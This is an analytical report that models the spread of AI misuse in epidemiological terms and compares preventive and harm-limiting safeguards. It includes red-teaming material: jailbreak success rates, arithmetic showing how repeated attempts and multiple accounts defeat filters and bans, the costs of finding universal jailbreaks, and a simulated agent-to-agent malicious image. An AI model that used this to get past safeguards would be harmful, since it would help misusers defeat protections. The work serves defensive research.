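Nobody seems to have estimated how many further incidents an act of AI misuse inspires, but researchers have estimated imitation for other harms. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) analysed 232 mass killings in the United States between 2006 and 2013, and 188 school shootings between 1998 and 2013. Its model divides events into a slowly changing baseline, which would occur anyway, and a temporary increase after each event. The size of the increase gives the average number of further events that one event inspires, or its reproduction number under the conditions of the time.

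Each mass killing with firearms inspired an estimated 0.30 more (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), and each school shooting inspired an estimated 0.22 more (0.10 to 0.42). In both cases the effect lasted about 13 days on average. Later events were not concentrated near the earlier ones, which is consistent with people responding to national news coverage. For shootings in which at most three people died, the evidence of contagion was not statistically significant, perhaps because those shootings received less attention.

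All these estimates are below 1, so imitation leads to more killings, but each chain of imitators soon ends. A new chain starts only when someone acts independently.

Lankford and Tomek (2017) dispute the finding. They used the same data on mass killings and found no significant contagion when they compared how many killings fell within 14 days of the previous one with the number expected if the timing were random. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test could hardly have detected the effect. Random timing would put about 69% of events within 14 days and the contagion model about 71%, because the model predicts more events than random timing in the first week but fewer in the second, and these differences nearly cancel out. The contagion model fitted the day-by-day pattern better than random timing did. This is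 a good answer to that test, but it comes from members of the original team and uses the same 232 events.

Timing alone cannot prove imitation, because anything that briefly raises the risk of an event can produce a similar cluster. The release of a more capable AI model, or a weakness shared by many deployments, could cause a burst of misuse by people who have never heard of one another.

The strength of imitation can also change quickly with publicity. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* modelled deaths and calls to a crisis line after a celebrity's suicide in 2014. In the model, there was a tripling of one of the contagion rates, which governs deaths among people already considering suicide. An R measured in quiet months could therefore be far too low for the weeks after a widely reported incident.

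The figures for shootings are a poor guide to AI misuse because mass killing requires a rare willingness to kill, and imitation mostly spreads a motive. A jailbreak can give an easy method to thousands of people who already have a motive, as videos did when they showed how to steal certain Hyundai and Kia models. If a post about a jailbreak reaches 1,000 people, 1% of them try it and 20% of those succeed, it leads to two further incidents. These numbers are illustrative, and cutting any one of them by more than half would bring the result below 1.

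A chain keeps growing only if the copiers also post the method, improve it or attract attention that brings in others. If they use the method quietly, the chain stops after one round, however many copiers there are. Their number then depends on how many people saw the original post and how long the method kept working.

The available reports of AI misuse do not settle how often it spreads from one incident to the next. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its Claude models for espionage. According to Anderson, the group split harmful work into innocent-looking tasks and gave them to separate agents. Others could copy that approach, but the case involves one group and includes no count of imitators. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions 60,000 successful attacks, which shows that working methods are plentiful but not how many people learned theirs from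 someone else. AI companies could investigate this in their own logs by finding the first use of a method, then counting how many other accounts used it before and after it became public.

### Independent misuse

Tetanus bacteria live in soil and enter the body through wounds. People do not pass the disease to each other, so the vaccine protects only those who receive it.

Like tetanus, misuse does not spread from one case to the next when each person acts for their own reasons, works out their own method and tells nobody. Examples include a fraudster who has a chatbot polish scam emails and a person who secretly generates images to harass a former partner. R is zero for such misuse, and a safeguard prevents incidents in proportion to its coverage and efficacy.

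Real misuse is probably a mixture, in which independent incidents occur steadily and some of them inspire others. Let a be the number of independent incidents each month, and let each incident cause R more on average, where R is below 1. Once the monthly total T has settled, it consists of the independent incidents plus those caused by other incidents:

T = a + R × T

T × (1 − R) = a

T = a / (1 − R)

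This is the average chain length given earlier, 1/(1 − R), multiplied by the number of chains that start each month. The table shows the monthly total for an example with 100 independent incidents.

| R | Total incidents | Caused by other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

Misuse never dies out in this model, however small R becomes, because new independent incidents keep occurring. If R is 1 or more, total misuse grows until something outside the model stops it, such as a fix for the method or a shortage of people willing to try it.

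A safeguard can prevent many incidents even when R is already below 1. Suppose R is 0.8, there are 100 independent incidents, and a safeguard halves the chance that any attempt succeeds, whether the idea was original or copied. Independent incidents fall to 50 and R falls to 0.4, so the total drops from 500 to 83. If R had been zero, the same safeguard would have cut the total only from 100 to 50. With R at 0.8, halving only the independent incidents would reduce the total from 500 to 250, and halving only R would reduce it to 167.

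### How uncertain estimates of R affect the total

In this formula, R equals the share of incidents caused by earlier incidents, so researchers can estimate it by working out which incidents arose independently. Towers and colleagues estimated an R of 0.28 for all 232 mass killings, which implies that earlier killings inspired about 65 of them.

Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, used a similar model but did not assume that an event's effect fades at a particular rate. About 10% to 54% of shootings in their four datasets counted as independent, which corresponds to an R between 0.46 and 0.90 under the steady-state formula. Each independent shooting would then account for about 2 to 10 shootings, including itself, compared with 1.4 under the earlier estimate.

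The studies define shootings differently, which explains some of the gap, and their models may explain more of it. Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant rate of independent events and let an event influence others more than a year later. If shootings became more common for some unrelated reason, their estimate of contagion could wrongly include part of the rise. Towers and colleagues let the baseline change over time, which reduces this risk.

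The same difficulty would affect any estimate for AI misuse, perhaps more severely, because AI use is growing quickly and misuse would probably grow with it even if nobody copied anyone. An analyst who assumed a constant baseline could easily estimate R to be close to 1 when the true value was near zero.

### Which kinds of misuse spread

The table gives a rough judgement for several kinds of AI misuse. It includes self-spreading malware because researchers have built a working prototype in an isolated network (Mogensen 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*).

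| Kind of misuse | How one incident could cause another | Estimate of R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions passed between agents | An infected agent passes them on | 1.3 to 2.1 in one set of simulations, none from real use |
| Malware that uses AI to spread | Each infected machine attacks others | None from real use |
| Published jailbreaks | Readers reuse the method and may repost it | None |
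| Widely reported attacks | People imitate the example | None for AI |
| Private fraud and harassment | Only if the offender shares or sells the method | None, but probably close to zero |

A kind of misuse can move from one row to another. A fraudster who works alone causes no further incidents until they start selling their prompts. Even if a spying operation guards its methods closely, a public report about it can give others the idea.

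The threshold formula fits networks of agents best. An operator can log how many other agents each one contacts, test how often a harmful message gets through, and multiply the two to estimate R0. The operator can also change the number of contacts directly. Wu and colleagues found that two test environments meant to be separate could exchange data under the default settings of a common tool, and that disconnecting the receiving one from the network stopped this. The formula fits people who copy each other less well, because nobody can count their contacts and AI companies see only the attempts made on their own systems.

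## Safeguards that make misuse less likely, and the coverage they need

Refusal training and filters make some attempts at misuse fail. Where misuse spreads from one person or agent to the next, each failed attempt also prevents the misuse it would have led to, so the threshold formula can treat these safeguards like a partly effective vaccine. Efficacy, e, is now the fraction by which a safeguard lowers the chance of an incident in a deployment that carries it. The coverage needed is again f* = (1 − 1/R0) / e. The table uses illustrative values.

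| R0 | f* at e = 0.5 | f* at e = 0.8 | f* at e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 42% | 35% |
| 3 | no coverage suffices | 83% | 70% |
| 5 | no coverage suffices | 100%, with no margin | 84% |

A safeguard that cannot end the chains still slows them. With an R0 of 3 and 50% efficacy, a single incident would lead to 243 incidents in the fifth round if no systems in the fleet carried the safeguard, and about 8 if all of them did.

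The value of e is hard to know because testers usually publish the share of attempts that get past a safeguard, which can be very different from the share of misusers who do.

### Repeated attempts

Someone who wants to misuse an AI system can keep trying, whereas few people try to catch a disease. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and every attempt would succeed without the filter. The chance that the filter stops all n attempts is 0.95ⁿ. For 50 attempts this is about 0.08, so about 92% of people who try 50 times get through at least once.

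| Attempts stopped | Succeed within 1 try | Within 10 | Within 50 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If everyone inspired by an incident tries 50 times, the 95% filter stops only 8% of those people, so e is 0.08 and the filter can end chains only if R0 is below about 1.08. But if an infected agent sends each agent it meets a single message, e is 0.95, and at an R0 of 3 the filter needs to cover 70% of the fleet. The same filter could therefore stop a message from spreading among agents but barely slow a method that spreads among determined people.

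### Leaky or all-or-nothing?

This calculation treats the filter as leaky, meaning that each attempt has a new chance of success. That is partly realistic, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, as SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes. But a filter may also stop one method every time and miss another every time, in which case repeating the blocked method doesn't help and anyone who knows the other method always succeeds.

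People also differ in skill and persistence. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests with prizes for getting past the models' safeguards. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 testers (26%) ever succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each.

The average tester made more than 1,200 attempts. If all testers had tried equally often, with an independent 2.8% chance of success each time, nearly everyone would have succeeded. Fewer did, perhaps because some testers were much more skilled than others, which would make the safeguards closer to all-or-nothing for each tester. Or most may have given up early, since someone who makes 11 attempts at 2.8% has only a 27% chance of succeeding. The totals can't distinguish these explanations, but success rates for individual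 testers, grouped by number of attempts, could.

Differences in skill protect a system less once people share methods. A person can copy a published jailbreak without the skill to find one, and people mostly publish methods that have already worked. Against copied jailbreaks, the same safeguard may have an efficacy near zero until the developer fixes the weakness. A block rate averaged over all kinds of attack would then overstate e for the copied attempts that make up a chain.

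### Account bans and the cost of trying

An account ban limits the number of attempts. If a developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, a person facing the 95% filter has a 23% chance of getting through first. With ten accounts, the same person gets 50 attempts, and the chance rises back to 92%. Bans therefore depend on identity checks that stop people from opening new accounts.

Cost can discourage people even without a fixed limit. Let c be the cost of an attempt, in money or time, and let q be its chance of success. A person needs 1/q attempts on average, so

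average cost of one success = c / q

If an attempt at misuse costs $10 and has a 5% chance of success, a success costs $200 on average. Doubling the cost of an attempt or halving its chance of success raises this to $400. If a success is worth V to someone, further attempts are worthwhile on average only while the cost of each attempt, c, is less than q × V, where q is its chance of success.

The effort of repeated attempts can therefore divide misusers into two groups. Those with little to gain give up or move to a less protected system, while those with much to gain keep trying until they succeed. Even a filter that fails once in 20 attempts may be enough to deter the first group. This assumes that people estimate their chances correctly and do not improve with practice.

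### The same weakness in every copy

Copies of a model are identical, unlike the immune systems of people who receive the same vaccine, so a method that defeats one copy will usually defeat another if they have the same filters and settings. Those settings can matter a great deal. In Cisco's *Proprietary problems*, a test of 15 models by a company that sells security products, the success rate of attacks that run over several messages was 45 percentage points lower for one model when its reasoning mode was on.

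Shared weaknesses make average efficacy misleading. Suppose the whole fleet carries a safeguard with 80% average efficacy, R0 is 3, and five people each publish a different method. If the safeguard has an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, R is 0.6 for all five methods, and each publication leads to an average of 0.13 incidents in the fourth round.

Now suppose the safeguard always stops four of the methods and never stops the fifth. Its average efficacy is still 80%, but the fifth method spreads with an R of 3 and leads to 81 incidents in the fourth round. Averaged over all five methods, that is about 16 incidents per publication. Wider coverage would not help, because the fifth method works in every deployment.

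Protection can also fail everywhere on the same day, because a jailbreak posted in the morning can reach users of every copy of a model by the evening. A vaccine's protection usually fades at different times in different people, and a new variant that escapes it has to spread by contact. Once a jailbreak has spread, the speed of the repair matters more than coverage. If each round of copying takes a week and R0 is 3, the rate of incidents grows to about 1.2 times its starting level when the repair takes one day, and to 81 times when it takes four weeks.

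The operator of a hosted service can at least repair or switch off every copy at once. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to disable both for all customers to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. The restrictions have since ended, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

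The account of how little the bypass achieved comes from the company whose product was at stake. The case still illustrates the difference between a narrow weakness, which lowers e only for the requests it covers, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful requests. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports on a Frontier Model Forum proposal to grade jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to use.

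### From effort to efficacy

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the effort needed to get past a safeguard and then estimating how many misusers that effort would deter. A count of blocked attempts does not show how many people will give up. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer and "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

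Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would need to ask. Paid testers, called a red team, then try to get useful answers despite the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer then plots requests fulfilled against time spent.

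Banning testers would interrupt their work and make the results erratic, so the developer tests bans separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

The next step is a model of how the extra time affects risk. Let a be the expected number of projects a year in which a novice tries to cause large-scale harm, and D the expected damage if one succeeds. Then

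yearly risk = a × D × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people are willing to persist and on how their chance of success grows with time. Without safeguards, someone who makes Q requests a day takes r/Q days to make r requests. Safeguards add a delay, E(r), so the person reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, and some people give up before then.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how to turn that delay into a value of e. Suppose a harmful project takes 100 hours with an unprotected model, and safeguards add 200 hours. If 40% of would-be misusers are willing to spend at least 100 hours but only 5% would spend 300, the safeguard cuts the share who finish from 40% to 5%, an efficacy of 1 − 5/40, or 88%. If 30% would spend 300 hours, the same delay gives an efficacy of only 25%. Efficacy therefore depends on how much time misusers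 are willing to spend as well as on the safeguard.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards after someone releases a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level. Their hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks, and allows itself a month to bring rising risk under control or restrict access. The three-month delay occurs because novices need a long time to complete the harmful project. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

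The model also leaves out contagion. Attempts are independent in the model, and releasing a jailbreak in the simulation does not change how many people try. If news of the jailbreak attracted imitators, risk could pass the limit sooner. An analyst could add contagion by letting the number of attempts grow with earlier successes, but would need an estimate of how many people each success inspires.

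### Published measurements

Recent tests of leading models find high block rates for single attempts. Gray Swan's tests use jailbreaks, some of them several messages long, to request help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column of the table extends the biological results to 50 attempts by assuming that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical attacks that succeed | Biological attacks that succeed | At least one biological success in 50 |
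|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

A success rate of 2.9% means e is 97% only if every attack would have worked on an unprotected model. If half would have failed anyway, for instance because the model lacked the knowledge, e would be 94%.

In Cisco's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.2% of the time with a single message and 11% of the time with a longer exchange. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.7% and 25%. An attacker sending independent single messages would need about 5 tries on Claude and 10 on GPT-5.4 to match the success rates of longer exchanges. But three Amazon models resisted longer exchanges better than single messages.

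Other testers measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, ran the same automated search on four models. It estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 for $58 and in Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

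These figures measure what it takes to discover a jailbreak. Copying a published one takes almost none of that, so making discovery harder delays the start of a chain but does little to slow one that is under way. The figures also apply to attackers who use FAR.AI's tools with little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long experts take to jailbreak AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and reports that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the increase as from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system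 it tested.

A 40-fold increase in effort need not reduce misuse 40-fold, because the effect depends on the user. Several extra hours of work may deter someone who is merely curious, but add little to a project someone already plans to spend weeks on. A novice might need much longer than AISI's experts, or never succeed alone. Automation could reverse some of the gain. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

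A safeguard's effectiveness can also change after release. SecureBio regularly gives models from ten developers a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change may just have made the model more useful, but it means a test at launch may not describe the same model a few months later.

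A model can achieve a perfect block rate by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. If developers raise e by blocking more harmless requests, customers may turn the safeguard off or choose another model, which lowers coverage.

### Protection that spreads by itself

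So far, a safeguard has protected only the deployments where somebody installed it. Some vaccines, however, can spread between individuals. Researchers have developed transmissible vaccines for wildlife, for example to protect rabbits against myxomatosis.

Nuismer, May and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling epidemics with transmissible vaccines*, modelled vaccines that spread weakly, with a reproduction number below 1. Such a vaccine dies out when health workers stop giving it, which also limits its opportunities to evolve. It can still reach many people. With a reproduction number of 0.9, each person they vaccinate leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 vaccinated people in total, as long as almost everyone they meet is still susceptible.

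The table compares this vaccine with an ordinary one given at the same rate. The middle column applies when vaccination starts before the disease arrives, and the last two apply when vaccination and the disease start together.

| Disease | R0 | Time to reach the threshold, compared with an ordinary vaccine | Population infected, ordinary vaccine | Population infected, transmissible vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
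| Influenza | 2 | 58% | 58% | 31% |
| SARS | 3 | 46% | 84% | 74% |
| Smallpox | 6 | 39% | 96% | 94% |

With enough warning, the transmissible vaccine saves the most time against the most contagious disease. Once the epidemic has begun, it does little against that disease, which spreads too fast for the vaccine to catch up. The model assumes perfect, lifelong immunity and random contact. It also leaves out evolution, although a weakened virus used as a vaccine can evolve to cause disease again, as the oral polio vaccine has done.

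In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar defense for groups of AI agents. In their simulation, 128 agents talked in pairs and exchanged images from their memories. A malicious image, the "virus", made agents produce harmful output and keep passing the image on. The researchers gave 4 agents a program that recognized suspicious output and created a harmless image, the "cure". When choosing an image from memory, agents preferred the cure to the virus, so the cure spread through the same conversations, healing infected agents and protecting others.

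Without the defense, 94% to 99% of agents were infected in round 50. With it, at most about 3% were. An ordinary safeguard, which does not spread between agents, would have needed far wider coverage. In a simple model where agents can be reinfected, each infected agent infects one other on average once the infection reaches a steady level. The uninfected share is then 1/R0, so the infected share is 1 − 1/R0, which is also the threshold coverage for a perfect safeguard. By this rough calculation, a perfect ordinary safeguard would have had to cover at least 94% of the agents, compared with 3% for Cowpox.

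Repeated encounters helped the defender here, because a protected agent usually met the virus several times and had to recognize it only once to start spreading the cure. The detection program missed 12.5% of cases when it examined one exchange but only 3% when it examined three, though examining three also produced more false alarms.

However, the cure reached most agents late. About 90% caught the virus at some point, so the defense would do little against a message that causes lasting harm the first time it reaches an agent. With 16 protected agents instead of 4, the cure appeared sooner and the share infected at any one time peaked at about 40%. The written warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested acts earlier, because it keeps agents from adopting a harmful message.

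Attackers can repurpose a cure that spreads. When the researchers turned a copy of the cure into a new virus, it caused a second, smaller outbreak. They proved that the cure eventually clears the infection if it converts infected agents faster than the virus converts cured ones, but the proof relies on simplifying assumptions such as unlimited memory. All their experiments used one simulated environment in which every agent ran the same model.

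## Safeguards that limit the harm of each incident

Therapeutic safeguards don't prevent incidents but make them less harmful. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a payment card with a $500 spending limit. Someone can still trick the agent into buying things for them, but they can't steal more than $500. A safeguard's severity reduction, s, is the fraction by which it lowers the harm of an incident. If the thief would otherwise have spent $2,000, s is 75%.

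Permission limits work in a similar way. An agent that can read a customer database but not change it does less damage when an attacker hijacks it. Fast shut-off limits how long the damage continues. If a hijacked agent does harm at a steady rate and the operator stops it after one hour instead of four, s is again 75%. If the total damage doubles every hour, stopping the agent three hours sooner prevents seven eighths of it.

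Other therapeutic safeguards are independent of the AI system. A hospital with a backup generator suffers less from an attack on the power grid, whichever model the attackers used.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes AI harm as a chain of events in which a developer builds a system, people gain access to it, and someone uses it dangerously. That use leads to a first harmful event, the "initial harm", which then has wider effects. The paper divides measures that act on the later links into three groups. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence reduces the initial harm, and remedy reduces the damage that follows.

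In one of their examples, a criminal uses a language model to write emails that trick a company's employees into revealing secrets. For avoidance, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find. For defence, it can train employees to recognise such emails and let very few of them see the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep misleading documents on its servers, so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful. Remedies for an attack on the power grid include drills for restarting the grid and compensation schemes that spread the cost.

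If we count the initial harm as the incident, avoidance is leaky, remedy is therapeutic, and defence can be either. Training that stops an employee from answering the email prevents the incident, while strict access rules may only reduce the number of files the intruder gets. Clymer and colleagues similarly distinguish between measures outside the AI system that lower an attempt's chance of success and those that lower the expected harm if it succeeds.

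Screening of DNA orders is harder to classify. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Screening prevents incidents if an incident means an attack with a pathogen, but it limits the harm if an incident means a chatbot giving someone instructions for a weapon, because the screening comes later.

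A safeguard's effect on spread depends on whether it interrupts what other people would copy. A person whose DNA order fails screening may already have posted the jailbreak that produced the instructions. Screening would then prevent most of the harm but leave the jailbreak's reproduction number unchanged.

Defences outside the AI system also change what coverage means. For backup generators, f is the share of hospitals that have one, not the share of AI deployments that carry a safeguard. The generators help even when the attacker uses a downloaded model with no safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues argue for such measures largely because, as training becomes cheaper, more developers will be able to build dangerous systems and some will release them unprotected. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which discusses models that anyone can download, also recommends preparing for misuse, but in addition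 to controls on the models, not instead of them.

There is little evidence of how well these preparations work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with shocks from AI, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts them to individual companies. The latter also cites a reason to expect too little investment in these preparations: their benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation gains much from paying for them.

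### Total harm

Let N be the number of incidents and h the average harm of an incident when no therapeutic safeguard is in place. Total harm, H, is then

H = N × h

Now suppose that a share f of the fleet carries a therapeutic safeguard and that incidents strike deployments at random. The average harm of an incident becomes

(1 − f) × h + f × (1 − s) × h = h × (1 − f × s)

and total harm becomes

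H = N × h × (1 − f × s)

If a fraction f of the fleet carries the safeguard, and the safeguard reduces the harm of each incident by a fraction s, total harm falls by f × s. When s is 80%, coverage of 25% cuts harm by 20%, coverage of 50% cuts it by 40%, and full coverage cuts it by 80%. Each extra percentage point of coverage prevents the same amount of harm, so there is no threshold to reach. A company that installs the safeguard gets the full benefit immediately, whatever other companies do, but its safeguard doesn't protect them.

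By contrast, the indirect benefit of a vaccine that prevents infection can be much larger than the direct one. Lin and colleagues give the example of 500,000 people facing a disease with an R0 of 1.2. Without a vaccine, 157,000 of them catch it, but only 65,000 do if 10% have a perfect vaccine. Of the 92,000 infections prevented, 15,700 would have been in vaccinated people. A vaccine that prevented all illness but no infections would spare only those 15,700 people from illness, about a sixth as many.

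Lin and colleagues find that, below the threshold, the indirect benefit is roughly 1/(R0 − 1) times the direct benefit. It is five times as large at an R0 of 1.2, equally large at 2, and a third as large at 4. Preventing infection therefore has the greatest advantage when R0 is just above 1.

### The two kinds of safeguard compared

The next table compares a leaky and a therapeutic safeguard of equal strength, where f × e and f × s are both 0.4 (for example, if each covers half the fleet and is 80% effective). Ten independent incidents occur each month, and each does one unit of harm if nothing limits it. The totals use the earlier formula a / (1 − R), and all values are illustrative.

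| R0 | Monthly harm with no safeguard | With the leaky safeguard | With the therapeutic safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 (40% less) | 6 (40% less) |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 7.3 (49% less) | 8.6 (40% less) |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8.6 (57% less) | 12 (40% less) |
| 0.8 | 50 | 11.5 (77% less) | 30 (40% less) |
| 1.5 | keeps growing | settles at 60 | keeps growing |

When misuse doesn't spread, the two safeguards are equally good. But at an R0 of 0.8, the leaky safeguard reduces the independent incidents from 10 to 6 and lowers R to 0.48, so total incidents fall from 50 to 11.5. The therapeutic safeguard makes the 50 incidents less harmful on average but doesn't prevent any of them, so it would need an f × s of 0.77 to match the leaky safeguard.

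At an R0 of 1.5, the leaky safeguard lowers R to 0.9 and ends the growth in harm. With the therapeutic safeguard, harm still grows by half in each round of copying. Its 40% reduction in the harm of each incident delays any given level of total harm by only about 1.3 rounds, or nine days if a round takes a week.

The two kinds of safeguard therefore differ only to the extent that misuse spreads. For private fraud, where R0 is probably close to zero, a developer can choose whichever reduces harm more for the money. For messages that pass between agents, preventing incidents is usually worth more than limiting the harm of each one.

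A developer can also use both kinds of safeguard, and the harm then depends on which deployments each one covers. Suppose R0 is 0.8 and each safeguard covers half the fleet with 80% effectiveness. If both cover the same half, monthly harm falls from 50 to 10. If they cover different halves, it falls to 3.8, because five sixths of the incidents that remain after the leaky safeguard is applied happen in the half it doesn't cover. In practice, deployments without filters may also be the hardest to equip with other safeguards, which would make defences outside the AI system more valuable.

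### Vaccines that protect against disease but not infection

Epidemiologists made much the same comparison during the Covid-19 pandemic, when early trials had shown that vaccines prevented illness but had not shown whether they prevented infection. *COVID-19 vaccines that reduce symptoms but do not block infection* (Swan, Bracis and colleagues, 2021) modelled King County in Washington State with two hypothetical vaccines that were both 90% effective against illness. One prevented 80% of infections. The other prevented only 10% and worked mainly by stopping infected people from developing symptoms. Halving deaths over a year required vaccinating about 30% of the population with the infection-blocking vaccine or about 50% with the symptom-reducing one. Halving infections with the symptom-reducing vaccine required vaccinating about 65%.

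The symptom-reducing vaccine did this well largely because Swan and colleagues assumed that people who never develop symptoms are 56% as infectious as those who do. In a more pessimistic scenario, people without symptoms were 72% as infectious and testing found only people with symptoms. Vaccinating about 45% of the population then prevented 6% of infections and 15% of deaths. The reduction in deaths is well below the roughly 40% calculated from the f × s formula, probably because many people caught the virus before their turn to be vaccinated.

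*Analysis of the potential impact of durability, timing, and transmission blocking* (Haghpanah, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also found an advantage for vaccines that block transmission. With 50% efficacy, 50% coverage and an early start, these vaccines reduced deaths by 40% more than vaccines that only prevented disease. Blocking transmission helped less later in an outbreak.

*Mathematical Modeling of Vaccines That Prevent SARS-CoV-2 Transmission* shows a purely therapeutic effect more clearly. In one scenario, where the vaccine already made infected people 90% less infectious, raising its efficacy against symptoms from 50% to 90% substantially reduced deaths but not infections.

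In models of HIV vaccines, the effect on infections can be very different from the effect on deaths. *Potential Future Impact of a Partially Effective HIV Vaccine* (Phillips, Cambiano and colleagues, 2014) simulated an epidemic in southern Africa, and *Modeling HIV Vaccines in Brazil* (Fonseca, Forsythe and colleagues, 2010) simulated a smaller one. Some of the simulated vaccines did not prevent infection but lowered the amount of virus in the blood of vaccinated people who caught HIV, which slows the disease and makes them less infectious.

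| Model | Vaccine | Fall in new infections | Fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | Lowers virus tenfold | 14% | 8% |
| Southern Africa | Lowers virus a hundredfold | 32% | 13% |
| Southern Africa | Prevents 30% of infections | 52% | 11% |
| Brazil | Slows disease and reduces infectiousness | 46% | 30% |
| Brazil | Prevents 40% of infections | 73% | 30% |

The figures for southern Africa compare death rates from all causes, while those for Brazil count only AIDS deaths, so the two sets are not comparable. Within each set, the preventive vaccine stops far more infections but has a similar effect on deaths. One likely reason is that HIV kills slowly, so many people who die during the simulated period caught it before vaccination could prevent it. Reducing severity can bring benefits sooner, even when prevention achieves more in the long run.

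Reducing severity can also prevent more serious illness than blocking infection does. *Epidemiological and health economic implications of symptom propagation in respiratory pathogens* (Asplin, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) compared infection-blocking and symptom-reducing vaccines, each with 70% efficacy. Giving half the population the infection-blocking vaccine stopped the outbreak at an R0 of 1.5 but not at an R0 of 3. At the higher R0, the symptom-reducing vaccine prevented a larger number of severe cases under almost all the conditions tested. The infection-blocking vaccine still prevented more cases overall.

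The threshold formula helps explain this result. With 50% coverage and 70% efficacy, R falls from 1.5 to just below 1 in the milder outbreak, but only from 3 to 1.95 in the other. When R stays that high, the epidemic continues until too few people are left to infect, and a leaky vaccine delays many infections without preventing them. When R0 is 3, giving everyone a leaky vaccine with 40% efficacy lowers the share of people who ever catch the disease from 94% to 73%, a reduction of only 22%. By contrast, a vaccine that makes every case 40% less harmful cuts total harm by 40%.

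Whether this applies to AI misuse depends on whether attackers run out of targets. If they exploit a software flaw until they have hit every company that hasn't repaired it, a weak leaky safeguard may only postpone the damage, and limiting the harm of each attack would be better. But slowing the attacks may give companies time to repair the flaw, which the calculation leaves out. Fraud doesn't run out of targets in this way, because criminals can return to the same victims and deployments.

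When governments can't reach the threshold, they face a related choice between trying to eliminate a virus and trying to control it. *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* found that vaccination was unlikely to achieve herd immunity there, which supported an eventual move from elimination to control.

### When one incident can be a catastrophe

So far, h has been an average, which can hide the incidents that matter most. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur in a year, of which 999 do $10,000 of harm each and one does $1 billion. The total is about $1.01 billion, nearly all of it from one incident. A safeguard that prevents 90% of the harm in each small incident reduces the total by about $9 million, or less than 1%. Capping the harm of every incident at $1 million reduces the total by 99%, to about $11 million.

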